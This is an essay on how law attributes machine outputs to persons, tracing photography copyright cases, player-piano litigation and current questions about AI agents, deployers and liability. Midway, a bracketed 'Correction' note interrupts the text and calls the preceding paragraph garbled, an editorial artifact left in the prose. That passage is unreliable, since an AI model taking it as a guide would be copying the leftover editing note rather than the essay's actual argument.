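# How Legal Systems Have Attributed Machine Outputs to Persons, and Which Tests Carry Over to AI Agents

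## What it means to attribute a machine's output to a person

In law, attributing an act or a product to a person means treating it as theirs. This usually happens without anyone noticing. Someone who paints a picture is its author, and someone who signs an order owes the price. Machines complicate attribution because they come between the person and the result. A camera forms the picture, a web shop accepts an order while its owner is asleep, and a chatbot composes a sentence that no employee has read. An output is anything a machine produces or does, including a tune, a purchase or a deleted file. Judges and legislators have had to decide whom to attribute such outputs to since photographs came before the courts in the 1860s. The same question has since arisen over player pianos, computer-generated works, automated contracts and, most recently, false statements from AI systems.

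The law can attribute something to a person who did not physically produce it, whether or not a machine is involved. In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v The Securities Commission Co*, decided in 1995, Lord Hoffmann explained that a company acts only in the sense that somebody's act counts as the company's under "the applicable rules of attribution". In 2001, the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts rules of international law, took a similar position on states. International law sets the criteria for whether conduct is a state's, and a factual link between the conduct and the state is not enough on its own.

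Security specialists use "attribution" more loosely, to mean finding out who carried out a cyberattack. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution, and treats only legal attribution as having normative weight in the law of state responsibility.

### Cause, credit and accountability

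"Whose output is it?" can mean who caused it, who gets the credit for it, or who has to answer for it. When someone paints with a brush, the answer to all three is the painter, which is probably why people treat them as one question.

A court need not attribute a machine's output to the same person for every purpose. Suppose a company designs a wildlife camera that automatically determines when to shoot and how wide to frame. A nature reserve buys one, fixes it to a post by a river and leaves it running. A volunteer asks the camera's software for otters at dawn, picks one of the four hundred frames it returns, and wins a photography prize with it. The picture also shows a neighbour, recognisable through a lit window, getting out of her bath. She is in it because the camera automatically used a wide frame, which was a result of the company's design. The volunteer gets the prize, but the neighbour's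 complaint will most likely go to the reserve, which chose the camera's position and direction. A court might assign credit and responsibility differently, and might well find that the volunteer did too little to hold the copyright.

Causation settles little, even though it looks like the most factual of these questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, English-speaking legal systems usually apply the "but-for" test, under which the defendant's action is a cause if the victim would not have suffered the harm as she did without it. Everyone in the example meets this test, because there would be no picture without the company's software, the reserve's post or the volunteer's request. The test also sometimes leaves out people it should include. If two volunteers had independently asked for the same shot, neither request would have been necessary,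 and a strict but-for test would clear them both. Some legal theorists therefore count as a cause any necessary member of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. This definition includes both volunteers, but also many other people.

Courts shorten the list with a further requirement, "proximate" or "legal" cause, which has no precise definition. It excludes, among other things, harms that were too remote from the act, that nobody could foresee or that came about in a freakish way. Under this requirement, a person who later steps in and deliberately does the harm also usually relieves whoever acted earlier of responsibility. If an intruder had turned the camera to face the house, for example, the reserve would probably not be responsible. But the encyclopedia's conditions for this rule require a responsible human being acting voluntarily, so a camera's selection of a frame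 does not meet them.

A person can be accountable for something without having caused it. *Causation in the Law*, an earlier entry under the same title on the website of the legal philosopher John Gardner, notes that a person may be legally responsible for what his employee, his animal or his machine causes, whatever his own part in it. Lawyers say he "bears the risk". The entry also distinguishes responsibility, which is having to answer for something, from liability, which may or may not follow once the person has answered. Accountability covers both, so it can involve explaining and correcting what happened as well as paying or being punished.

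A person can also get credit for a work without having caused it. Cohen Ganot (2025) points out in *Scientific Muse and Misuse* that under the American rule on works made for hire, an employer who never touched a work is its author and owner. She also distinguishes authorship from ownership, which an author can sell, and from reputation, which includes prizes and a place in the list of names. The volunteer's prize is a matter of reputation, so it proves nothing about copyright.

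Some institutions deliberately tie credit to accountability. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author of a scientific paper to meet four conditions, one of which is agreeing to answer for the accuracy and integrity of the work. The committee tells journals not to list AI systems as authors because a system cannot do that. Copyright has no such condition. The law professor Ryan Abbott, in an interview for BCS's *The impact of generative AI on authorship*, doubted that legal authorship is about accountability, but said that a legal person should still generally be liable when AI training or output infringes somebody's rights.

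### Who the answer can be

Most machines depend on a chain of people. The developer builds the system, the deployer puts it into operation and sets its permissions, and the user gives it a particular task. One company may fill two or all three of these roles.

The deployer, the company that runs an AI agent, is easy to overlook. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking steps itself, with tools such as a browser or a payment account. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who sends an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the deployer has a deal with the more expensive seller. The shopper set the task and the price limit, but the deployer's interest determined which seller the agent chose.

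In 1986 the law professor Pamela Samuelson gave five possible answers to who should be the author of a program's output: the user, the computer, the program's developer, the developer and the user jointly, or nobody. With the deployer added, her list also covers who might be blamed for the output. Whether people share responsibility often depends on what each of them knew. *Operational Agency* (2026) analyzes the same harm with two different users, and its analysis points squarely at the developer when the user is naive, but heavily at both the developer and the user when the user is sophisticated.

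Some reformers have proposed treating the machine itself as a legal person. In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for robots. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) places this proposal among the more radical responses to autonomous machines. More recently, Goodyear's *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, argued that when an AI system's output copies a protected work, the system should be the infringer, as a fictitious legal person. A reply in the same magazine's *AI and Copyright Law* called the idea "unnecessarily tortuous and possibly self-defeating". The AI has no money to compensate anyone, and the proposal would in effect exempt users and leave producers with only limited secondary liability.

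The practical objection seems right to me under present law, because a human agent who misbehaves can lose money or go to prison, and software can do neither.

[Correction: the paragraph just above is garbled and should be replaced with this sentence: "A human agent who misbehaves can lose money or go to prison, as Riedl and Desai observe, and software can do neither."]

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that because an AI agent cannot owe a duty, someone else must bear it. Ginsburg and Budiardjo addressed credit for a machine's output in *Authors and Machines* (2019), where they dismissed machine authorship as the wrong question and turned to the people who design and use the machine.

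Ordinary people do blame machines, though. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) had mock jurors divide fault twice, first with the AI system as a candidate and then without it. One participant initially assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI as an option, the same participant assigned 12% to the victim, 47% to the deployer and 41% to the user. Less than half of the AI's share went to the deployer, and some of it went to the victim. This is only one juror's response, but it illustrates that some person has to bear any share of fault assigned to a machine.

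The remaining possibility is that an output is attributed to nobody. This leaves an authorship gap if no person gets credit for the output, and a liability gap if no person answers for it. People can easily see a liability gap where none exists. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, recounts how New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in 2024, told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that advice, but the city had deployed the chatbot, and the Harvard researchers Farrar interviewed treat it as a system with a clear owner who must fix its mistakes. They worry more about agents that pass work to thousands of sub-agents, where no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

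### What four branches of law need from attribution

Courts adapt the rules of attribution to the law they are applying. In *Aquino v. Bondfield Construction Co* (2024), a company president and others had taken tens of millions of dollars from two companies through fake invoices. The bankruptcy statute allowed recovery of the money if the companies had intended to defraud a creditor. The Supreme Court of Canada attributed the president's intent to the companies. It refused to apply the usual exceptions for fraud and for acts that bring the company no benefit, because they would have undermined the statute. Law360 Canada's *SCC sheds new light on corporate attribution rules* quotes Justice Jamal's warning that a rule suited to one purpose may be unsuitable for another.

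Copyright gives the author of an original work exclusive rights to copy, distribute, display and adapt it. Attributing the work to an author determines who first owns those rights. In Britain and the United States, it generally also determines how long protection lasts, because the term runs until 70 years after the author's death, which assumes that the author can die. Asking for a work does not make a person its author. Ginsburg and Budiardjo give the example of the Little Prince, who tells a stranded airman to draw him a sheep. The airman is the author because he decides what the sheep looks like.

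Contract law enforces agreements. The Victorian jurist Frederick Pollock (*Pollock on the Law of Torts*) described the normal case as one party agreeing to terms that another offers. Attribution therefore has to supply a party and an agreement. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. The grocer in that sale needed to know who owed the money. Ayres and Balkin (2024) quote a Connecticut statute under which the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. Agency law uses "agent" differently, to mean someone who has consented to act for another person, the principal, and software cannot consent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a court must still be able to establish several things about every act of an AI agent, including whom it acts for, with what authority, and what rights and obligations follow.

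According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Defamation*, a defamation claim in the United States requires a false statement of fact that injures somebody's good name. Libel is written or otherwise fixed, and slander is spoken. Attributing the statement identifies who must defend it. Section 1 of Britain's Defamation Act 1996, *Responsibility for publication*, uses the word "author" for this purpose and defines it as the originator of the statement, excluding anyone who did not intend it to be published at all. The section gives a defence only to people who are not the author, editor or publisher, who took reasonable care, and who had no reason to know that they were contributing to a defamatory publication.

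Defamation is a tort, a legal wrong for which the victim can sue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* gives invasion of privacy and negligence as other examples, and damages as the usual remedy. Attribution in tort identifies the person who should have prevented the harm and must now remedy it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists the elements of negligence in the UK as a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm caused by the breach, and loss. The harm must also be foreseeable, which is harder to establish when an agent picks its own steps. A user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write and send one, but it is harder to foresee what else the agent may do in the process.

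### The three parts of an attribution test

An attribution test specifies what fact a court looks for, to whom the court attributes the output if it finds that fact, and what happens if no one qualifies. Every test that courts and legislatures have applied to machines, from the early photography cases to the statutes on automated contracts, can be divided into these three parts.

An old rule about animals illustrates these parts. In American tort law, a person who keeps a domestic animal and knows, or has reason to know, that it is abnormally dangerous is strictly liable for harm that results from that danger, which means they are liable even if they were not careless. The fact that triggers liability is possession together with that knowledge, and the person held liable is the keeper. If a stray dog with no keeper bites a passer-by, no one is liable under this rule, and the passer-by bears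 the loss.

Under the third part of a test, an output can still be attributed to someone when the required fact is missing. If a photographer has no employer, for example, the rule on works made for hire does not apply, and the photographer remains the author under the ordinary rule. Two tests can require the same fact and identify the same person, but when that fact is missing, one may attribute the output to someone else while the other attributes it to no one.

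AI agents cause the most trouble in the first part, because a court can only use a fact that somebody can prove. Mukherjee and Chang describe research agents that search the web and write long reports. The user decides what the report is for and the system chooses and weighs the sources, but nobody can reliably separate their contributions in the finished text. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that lawyers should stop trying to trace origins in such cases and treat human and machine contributions as equivalent when they allocate rights and responsibility. Their argument is strong against any test that depends on who shaped which part of an output. It is much weaker where the relevant fact lies outside the output, such as who switched the system on, whose account it used or who gave it permission to spend money, because a contract or a server log will often be enough to prove those facts.

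## The effective cause: who is the author of a photograph

When photographers began to sue people who copied their pictures, copyright lawyers had to ask for the first time whether a machine's output had an author. The inventors of photography had described it in ways that made authorship harder to claim. Farley, in *The Lingering Effects of Copyright's Response to the Invention of Photography* (2004), quotes a notice that Louis Daguerre circulated in 1838 to attract investors, in which he said that his instrument gave nature "the power to reproduce herself". If nature draws the picture, it is hard to see what the operator has done beyond setting up the equipment.

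A French state lawyer named Thomas made this objection before a Paris tribunal. The American law professor Henry Rogers, in *Protection by Copyright of Photographs* (1883), published a translation of the speech as a note to the New York Circuit Court's *Sarony v. Borrow-Giles Lithographic Co*. Thomas argued that a photographer's mental work ends too early. The French copyright act of 1793 protected painters, in his account, because a painter's mind keeps directing the hand, correcting and altering the work until it is finished. A photographer also imagines a picture, but the law does not protect pictures that are only imagined. Once he has set up the apparatus, he is "a complete stranger to what is taking place", and light would form the picture even if he left the room.

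Anyone who wanted copyright in photographs therefore had to explain why work done before the exposure should count and, if several people had shared that work, whose part counted.

### Mayer and Pierson in Paris

French judges already had some sympathy for Thomas's view. Rideau's *Nineteenth Century Controversies Relating to the Protection of Artistic Property in France* describes an 1834 ruling that Napoleon's death mask was not protected, because his doctor had simply taken a cast of the face. The 1793 act did not mention photographs, which did not yet exist.

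In 1861 the Paris portrait firm of Mayer and Pierson accused rivals of counterfeiting after they copied and sold its portraits of two prime ministers, Count Cavour and Lord Palmerston. The firm lost at first instance in January 1862. In April the Court of Paris ruled in its favour, holding that a picture made with a camera could be the product of the operator's thought, taste and intelligence. The judges looked for these qualities in the choice of viewpoint, the effects of light and shade and, for portraits, the pose, costume and accessories. Such choices gave a photograph the imprint of the photographer's personality. Rideau found the same phrase in a Bordeaux judgment of the year before, about telegraphed news.

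In November the Cour de cassation, France's highest court, refused to exclude photographs from the 1793 act as a class. The victory was narrow, because the Court of Paris had held only that some photographs qualify, and the Cour de cassation generally left lower courts to decide which works did. In December 1863 a Paris tribunal, in a case involving the photographer Disdéri, again described photographs as the result of mechanical and chemical processes. According to the note to the New York decision, the tribunal admitted that the operator sometimes shows taste in posing the model. A group of painters that included Ingres had meanwhile signed a protest against treating photography as art.

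Still, the court did answer Thomas in the April judgment, saying that work done before the exposure counts if it shows in the picture.

### The Fine Arts Copyright Act 1862

The British Parliament protected photographs in the same year, for a different reason. The Fine Arts Copyright Act 1862 gave the author of every original painting, drawing and photograph a copyright for life plus seven years. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Fine Arts Copyright Act 1862*, recounts that one MP objected to including photography because it was "a mechanical process". The Solicitor General, Roundell Palmer, more or less agreed, telling the House that a photograph was not, strictly speaking, a work of fine art. But he argued that photographers had gone to the Crimea, Syria and Egypt at great expense, and that it would be unjust to let other people profit by copying their pictures as soon as they got home.

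Palmer's argument is a good reason to protect photographs but a poor way to decide who their author is. If copyright is meant to reward expense, it should go to whoever paid for the voyage, even if that person never saw the pyramids.

In the Lords, Earl Stanhope raised the practical difficulty that if two people photographed the Colosseum from the same spot, nobody could tell the second photograph from a copy of the first. The Lord Chancellor replied that two photographers would hardly ever get exactly the same light and position. That is probably true, but it only helps to catch copyists, because a passing cloud can make two photographs differ without either photographer causing the difference.

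English judges required very little originality. Cooper (2018), in *Commentary on Graves' Case*, describes an 1869 dispute over a printseller's photographs of engravings. A man imprisoned for not paying penalties for infringing them argued that a photograph of an engraving was a copy and could not be original. Mr Justice Blackburn answered that all photographs are copies of some object, and accepted that every photograph was original in that sense. Cooper suggests that the court may have wanted to give printsellers the quick remedy against piracy that Parliament had intended for them, so his remark is perhaps weak evidence for a theory of photography. Still, the ruling meant that English claimants could expect little trouble over originality. The harder question was who the author was, because the Act did not define the term.

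### Nottage v Jackson

George Nottage and his partner, who traded as the London Stereoscopic Company, agreed with the captain of the Australian cricket team to photograph the whole side, and sent an employee to do it. (The New Zealand Herald's *Important Question of Copy Right* puts the team at the Oval in London, while the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony*, decided a year later, has the employee travelling to a country town.) The partners registered the picture in their own names, as its authors, and sued a photographer called Jackson when he pirated it. The trial judge held that the author was the man who had taken the negative, and in August 1883 the Court of Appeal dismissed the partners' appeal.

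The three appeal judges defined an author in different words. Brett, the Master of the Rolls, said it was the person who comes as near as anyone can to being the cause of the picture. In a group portrait, this is whoever positions the people and arranges the place, "the man who is the effective cause of that". Lord Justice Cotton said that an author makes the thing "as the inventive or master mind". Lord Justice Bowen said the author was the man who gives effect to the idea, fancy or imagination. Later accounts sometimes attribute Brett's phrase to Cotton and Cotton's to Brett, but the U.S. Supreme Court and MacGillivray's *A Treatise Upon the Law of Copyright* (1902) both attribute them as given here.

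The phrases do not mean quite the same thing. In the longer passage that MacGillivray prints, Brett accepts that someone can be the author just by standing in the room and giving orders, as long as his mind determines how the picture turns out. Cotton was more concerned to exclude people who only have ideas. He said the author is the person who makes the picture, not the person who suggests it. A photographer who lines up eleven cricketers and tells an assistant when to uncover the lens is the author under Brett's test, although the trial judge's wording might have favoured the assistant. Nottage and his partner had ordered the picture, arranged for it and paid for it, but they had no part in deciding how it looked.

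The ruling alarmed the trade. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, an MP named Macfarlane asked the Attorney General whether studio owners could still employ paid staff without forfeiting their copyright, and whether every existing copyright in a photograph was now invalid. The Attorney General had seen only a newspaper report of the ruling and would not commit himself.

Macfarlane's fear about employees was probably overstated. Under the 1862 Act, someone who paid for a picture to be made on their behalf owned the copyright unless they had agreed in writing to leave it with the artist. MacGillivray explains that the register had separate entries for the author and the proprietor. Nottage and his partner lost because they had claimed to be the authors as well as the proprietors. They could probably have won by entering their employee as the author and themselves as the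 proprietors.

### Burrow-Giles v. Sarony

Napoleon Sarony photographed Oscar Wilde in his New York studio in January 1882, at the start of Wilde's American lecture tour. The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company made 85,000 copies of one of the portraits, *Oscar Wilde No. 18*. *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony (US 1884)* (Ginsburg 2020), a collection of documents about the case, includes a surviving copy that carries the compliments of Ehrich Bros, a shop at Eighth Avenue and 24th Street.

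The company did not deny copying the picture. It argued that the Constitution allows Congress to protect only the writings of authors, and that a photograph is not a writing and a photographer is not an author. It also objected that the copyright notice read "N. Sarony" instead of giving his full first name. The Circuit Court rejected the objection about the name. Judge Coxe found the constitutional question doubtful, and held that a trial judge should not strike down an act of Congress while in doubt. Sarony received $600 for the plates and the 85,000 copies, and another $10 for copies found in the company's possession.

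The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in March 1884. Justice Miller's argument has six steps:

1. The Constitution lets Congress protect the writings of authors, and an author is the person to whom something owes its origin.
2. "Writings" cannot mean only books or handwriting. Congress protected maps and charts in 1790 and engravings in 1802, and in nearly a century nobody had disputed those rights. The word covers every form in which an author gives visible expression to the ideas in his mind.
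3. Photographs are missing from the early statutes probably only because photography did not yet exist. Congress may therefore protect them, so far as they represent the author's "original intellectual conceptions".
4. The company objects that a photograph mechanically reproduces whatever is in front of the lens and involves no originality. This may be true of ordinary photographs, and the Court decides nothing about them.
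5. The Patent Office examines inventions before it grants a patent, but nobody examines a work before it gets copyright. It is therefore all the more important that a claimant should prove originality in court.
6. Sarony has proved it. The trial court found that he made the picture entirely from his own mental conception. He gave the conception visible form by posing Wilde, selecting and arranging the costume, draperies and accessories, arranging the light and shade, and "suggesting and evoking the desired expression".

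The first half of this argument shows only that a photograph can have an author. Sarony's own claim depends on the findings in step six, which the Supreme Court accepted from the trial court without examining.

The findings are a rather better answer to Thomas than the French judges gave. In posing Wilde, Sarony did more than think about a picture. Before the lens opened, he had arranged a man, some clothes and a curtain to give his conception a material form, which the camera then recorded. Sarony commonly left the camera to an assistant, but on this reasoning that made no difference, because none of the findings concerns who operated it.

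The Court quoted Brett and Cotton in support. Under the effective-cause test that emerges from the two cases, an output belongs to the person whose conception and direction most nearly brought it about, even if someone else worked the machine. A picture has no author if nobody supplied its conception and direction. Lawyers still disagree about the Court's decision. Stephen Thaler, who wanted copyright in a picture that his AI system had generated, relied on it as an example of courts adapting copyright to new technology, whereas RightsTech's *Picture This* (2023) reads it as requiring some human agency.

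### Ordinary photographs

Most photographers arrange less of the scene than Sarony did for his portrait of Oscar Wilde. Justice Miller had left open whether ordinary photographs have an author, and American courts almost always found one. Farley observes that they did this awkwardly, by repeating the list of Sarony's actions nearly word for word.

In 1916, in *Pagano v. Charles Beseler Co.*, a New York court protected a photograph of the city's public library and the street in front of it. The photographer could not pose the building or the passers-by, but he had to judge when they and the light were right for the picture. Five years later, Judge Learned Hand wrote that no photograph, however simple, could be unaffected by the personal influence of its author.

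*Time Inc. v. Bernard Geis Associates* (1968) stretched the idea further. Abraham Zapruder was filming President Kennedy's motorcade with a home movie camera when the president was shot. He had plainly not conceived or directed what his film shows, but the court held that it was an original work because he had chosen the camera, film, lens and time, and had tried several places to stand before settling on one. Sarony had to prove that his picture came from his own mental conception, but by 1968 it was enough that a person had made some of the choices behind a picture.

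Judge Lewis Kaplan offered a way to classify these decisions in *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Co.* (2005), a case about a portrait of the basketball player Kevin Garnett. He held that a photograph can be original in its rendition (such as angle, lighting and exposure), in its timing, or in the creation of its subject. Sarony's case was mainly about creating the subject, and Zapruder's about being in the right place at the right time.

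Copyright in a photograph still requires a minimum of creativity, although a low one. In *Bridgeman Art Library v. Corel Corp.* (1999), Kaplan refused copyright in exact photographs of old paintings because the photographer had used skill only to copy them, without adding anything. Blackburn had allowed copyright in similar pictures in 1869. A Florida district court later found too little creativity in a dentist's before-and-after photographs of a patient's teeth, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2019.

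### The owner of the negative

Britain gave up this inquiry for most of the twentieth century. Under the Copyright Act 1911, the author of a photograph was whoever owned the original negative when it was made. The owner could be a company. Copyright lasted fifty years from the making of the negative, so its length did not depend on when the author died. If the London Stereoscopic Company owned the plate that its employee exposed, it would have counted as the author of the cricket picture, and no judge would have needed to ask who positioned the players. Palmer would presumably have approved of this rule, since whoever pays for the plates usually pays for the trip as well. The Copyright Act 1956 kept the rule in substance, giving authorship to the owner of the material on which the photograph was taken.

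A receipt can often prove who owns a negative, and because nearly every negative belongs to someone, the ownership test leaves hardly any photograph without an author. But the test gives odd results. If a photographer borrowed a friend's loaded camera, the friend became the author of every picture the photographer took with it.

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 returned to treating the person who creates a photograph as its author, as with a painting, and to a copyright term that depends on the author's death. An employer usually still owns the copyright in work an employee makes on the job, but without being its author. (For a work that a computer generates without a human author, the Act has a separate rule based on who made the necessary "arrangements".) The change was timely, because digital cameras were about to replace negatives. It also brought back the question in *Nottage*,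 since the Act does not explain what creating a photograph involves.

### Farley's criticism

Farley thinks the Supreme Court looked for Sarony's authorship in the wrong place, or at least in too few places. It credited him only with what he did in front of the camera, before the shutter opened. The opinion does not mention that photographers of the time could also retouch, crop, colour and rework their pictures. This is the part of the job that most resembles a painter's, and some photographers did it so that people would accept photography as art.

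In her view, the omission mattered outside copyright. Other courts were accepting photographs as reliable evidence on the understanding that nobody had interfered with the process. The Supreme Court could recognize Sarony as an author for staging the scene without challenging that understanding. If it had relied on retouching, lawyers might have begun to ask what else photographers had altered.

Farley also argues that the case left copyright favoring people who create things over people who select from what already exists. For example, the volunteer who picked one frame out of the four hundred taken by the nature reserve's camera may have made the best decision anybody made about that picture, but she was not its effective cause, because the picture already existed when she chose it.

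Locating authorship in the pose also meant that a photographer could infringe a picture by restaging it. A photographer named Rochlitz sold the copyright in *Grace of Youth*, a picture of a nude model. He later photographed the same woman in the same pose, now smiling and with a cherry stem between her teeth, and called it *Cherry Ripe*. In *Gross v. Seligman* (1914), an appeals court held that the new picture infringed the old one, even though it came from a fresh exposure, because Rochlitz had in effect copied his own arrangement.

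The best reply to Farley is that the Supreme Court decided one case on one set of findings. Sarony had proved what he did in front of the camera, and that was enough to establish authorship. The opinion does not make posing the only route to authorship, and later judges added timing, angle and the choice of lens without overruling anything. They treated the list of what Sarony did as evidence that he was the author, which is probably how Justice Miller meant it.

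This reading of the opinion is convincing, but it does not quite deal with the assumption Farley brings out, that the camera contributed nothing of its own. The trial court found that the picture came "entirely" from Sarony's conception, which is plausible only if the camera faithfully records whatever he puts in front of it. When a machine also determines the framing or the moment of exposure, the person's arrangement explains less of the result. Justice Miller had no reason to consider how much of the result that arrangement must explain for the person to count as the author.

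### A monkey and a security camera

In 2011 the British photographer David Slater was following a group of crested macaques in Indonesia when one of them pressed the shutter of his camera and took a picture of itself grinning. Slater says he had planned for something like this. He wanted a close-up of a macaque's face, so he put the camera on a tripod with a wide-angle lens, adjusted the settings and let the animals play with it.

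People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, an American campaign group, sued him in 2015 on behalf of the macaque, which it called Naruto, claiming that the animal owned the copyright. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) a federal appeals court held that animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act, because Congress has not authorised them to. It did not decide whether Slater was the author. The U.S. Copyright Office had by then listed a photograph taken by a monkey as an example of a work it would not register, but that example applies only if the monkey, rather than Slater, counts as having taken the photograph, which Slater disputed.

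By his own account, Slater was responsible for most of the rendition, including the lens and the exposure. The macaque provided the pose, the expression and the timing. Whether Slater is the effective cause depends on whether the test compares him with other candidates or requires him to have contributed enough himself, which the judges of the 1880s did not have to decide. Brett asked who came nearest to being the cause, and Slater meets that test easily because no other human being was involved. The U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the claimant had proved an original conception, which a claimant can fail to do even without a rival. The difference did not matter in *Nottage*, where the judges had an employee to compare with the owners. In *Burrow-Giles*, the only alternative to Sarony was no author at all, so the Court had to consider whether he had done enough.

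Under the American approach, Slater has a good case if he set up the camera to get a close-up of a macaque's face, because he got the picture he was trying to take. His case is weak if the macaque grabbed a camera he had put down.

Authorship is harder to assign when the picture comes from a security camera. Suppose a shopkeeper fixes one above the till, points it at the door and goes home. Overnight it records a burglar lit by the open drinks fridge, and the frame happens to make a wonderful portrait. If the author is whoever came nearest to causing the picture, it is the shopkeeper, because she chose the viewpoint. If she has to prove an original conception, she probably fails, because she wanted a record of whoever came through the door and had no particular picture in mind. Farley lists surveillance cameras among the cases that *Burrow-Giles* does not easily resolve. The shopkeeper's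 best precedent is Zapruder, who did not conceive what he filmed either, but he was there, pointing the camera at the president's car. Under the 1911 Act she would have counted as the author, provided that she owned the film.

A photographer can have a claim to authorship without being present when the picture is taken, so being at home in bed is not what defeats her claim. Wildlife photographers sometimes hide a camera beside a path that snow leopards use, light the spot, frame the empty rock and set up a beam for the animal to break. The photographer may be a hundred miles away when the shutter opens, but he has still chosen the viewpoint, the light and the setting. He also has a fair claim to the pose if the path leaves the leopard only one way to walk.

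## Whose act it is when a machine plays or copies: player pianos and volitional conduct

When music publishers sued over player pianos, the parties disagreed about whether a company copies a song by selling a strip of perforated paper that makes a piano play it. If neither the company nor the person at the piano copies the song, nobody is liable for using it. Nobody disputed who wrote the songs, whereas photographers had gone to court to prove that they were authors.

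### From the score to the keys

The most popular player of the time, the Pianola, was a large wooden box that stood in front of an ordinary piano. It had a row of wooden fingers, one for each piano key, and two pedals at the front (Con Díaz, 2020, *Encoding Music*). The user pumped the pedals to supply air while a paper roll slid over a row of valves. Whenever a hole in the roll passed over a valve, air flowed through the valve to the matching finger, which pressed its key.

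The person at the pedals still had some influence on the music. Faster pumping made the piano play faster, and some makers printed tempo and volume marks on the roll as a guide. In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), the US Supreme Court said that a successful performance depended largely on the operator's skill and experience.

Factories made piano rolls in three ways. In the first, an arranger worked from the printed score and marked the position and size of each hole on a sheet of paper. Another worker cut the holes by hand, and the corrected sheet became the pattern for a master from which a machine punched copies. Factories also duplicated other makers' rolls, or had a pianist play an instrument that recorded the performance as holes. In 1902 Americans had between 70,000 and 75,000 player pianos, and manufacturers made at least a million rolls for them.

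Several people therefore helped turn a composition into sound. In the American case, Adam Geibel wrote "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", and the White-Smith company of Boston published them as sheet music. An arranger turned the notes into holes, a factory punched the rolls, the Apollo Company sold them along with the players, and somebody at home worked the pedals. The arranger and the factory did something that looked like copying, but only the person at the pedals, who copied nothing, made the sound.

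### Boosey v Whight

The English courts took up the question in 1899, when the music publisher Boosey sued Whight, a distributor of rolls, over three songs, including "My Lady's Bower". Charles Cronin, in a comment published by George Washington University's law school, quotes Whight's defence that the rolls were "merely for causation and not for indication of the music", meaning that they made an instrument play the notes without showing anybody what the notes were.

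The trial judge agreed. No witness on either side had managed to read a melody from the holes, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would take the trouble to learn. But some of the rolls also reproduced the tempo and expression marks from Boosey's sheet music, and he ordered Whight to stop distributing those. Cronin finds this paradoxical, since the judge protected words such as "andante" but left the melody unprotected.

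Both sides appealed. In the Court of Appeal, Lindley, the Master of the Rolls, accepted that in one sense the makers had copied their rolls from Boosey's sheets. But Boosey's copyright covered only the sheets and gave no exclusive right to the sounds, to private performances or to any mechanism for producing the sounds. He distinguished playing from a sheet that a musician can see from playing with a perforated sheet that forms part of the mechanism. The court was willing to assume that a person could learn to sing from a roll, but nobody did, and it preferred to decide the case "on broad business lines".

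MacGillivray explained the decision two years later by comparing a roll with shorthand. He considered a story in shorthand a book, although only people with special training can read it, and he had no doubt that a story in raised characters for the blind was also a book. A perforated roll was not the same, he argued, because "no one in his senses" would use one in place of ordinary sheet music. This distinction depends on how people use the object, which is a sensible way to define a book but a strange way to decide whether the manufacturer owes the composer anything.

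### White-Smith v Apollo

In 1888 Judge Colt, a federal judge in Boston, described perforated strips as part of a machine in a suit over the song "Cradle's Empty, Baby's Gone". The Aeolian Company, the largest maker of player pianos, wanted copyright to cover the rolls. It offered publishers a royalty of ten percent of the list price or fifty cents a roll, whichever was lower, in return for the exclusive right to make rolls of their songs. The royalty would start only if the highest court ruled that copyright covered rolls and Aeolian decided that enough publishers had signed. Aeolian then paid for a lawsuit to get that ruling, with White-Smith as the plaintiff. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) quotes a pamphlet, written at Aeolian's request, that put the company's legal bill at $50,000.

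A contributor to the Mechanical Music Digest, an enthusiasts' mailing list, says that Whight was Aeolian's dealer in England. If so, the company's interests there had been on the other side.

Aeolian's lawyers now had to prove that people could read rolls. Con Díaz found their attempts in the trial record. George Gow, a professor of music at Vassar College, testified that he could read one "without difficulty", but did not offer to do it. His colleague Leonard McWhood reluctantly tried. He spent nearly twenty minutes working out only the opening chords before noticing that he was holding the roll upside down.

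Apollo won at trial in 1905 and again on appeal in *White-Smith Music Pub. Co. v. Apollo Co* (1906), where the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit called the playing device "the thing which appropriates the author's property". Taken literally, this makes the piano the infringer, but the court drew no conclusion about the people who made, sold or pedalled it.

The Supreme Court ruled for Apollo as well, in February 1908. Justice Day started from the copyright statute. It required composers to deposit copies with the Librarian of Congress and print a notice on a visible part of each one, and it made infringers forfeit a dollar for every sheet found in their possession. Congress had evidently been thinking of objects that people could look at. Day therefore adopted a definition of a copy as "a written or printed record of [the composition] in intelligible notation". The weight of the evidence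 was that even people who made rolls could not read them as music, so a roll was part of a machine and not a copy.

Day also reasoned that if rolls were copies, the cylinders of music boxes would be copies too, and he doubted that Congress had meant composers to suppress those. He also cited the Berne Convention of 1886, the main treaty on international copyright, under which making instruments that mechanically played copyrighted tunes was not an infringement. The United States had not joined the convention, but Day did not think Congress would have given foreign composers a right in America that Americans lacked abroad. He conceded that manufacturers might be using songs without paying for them, but said the composers should take that complaint to Congress.

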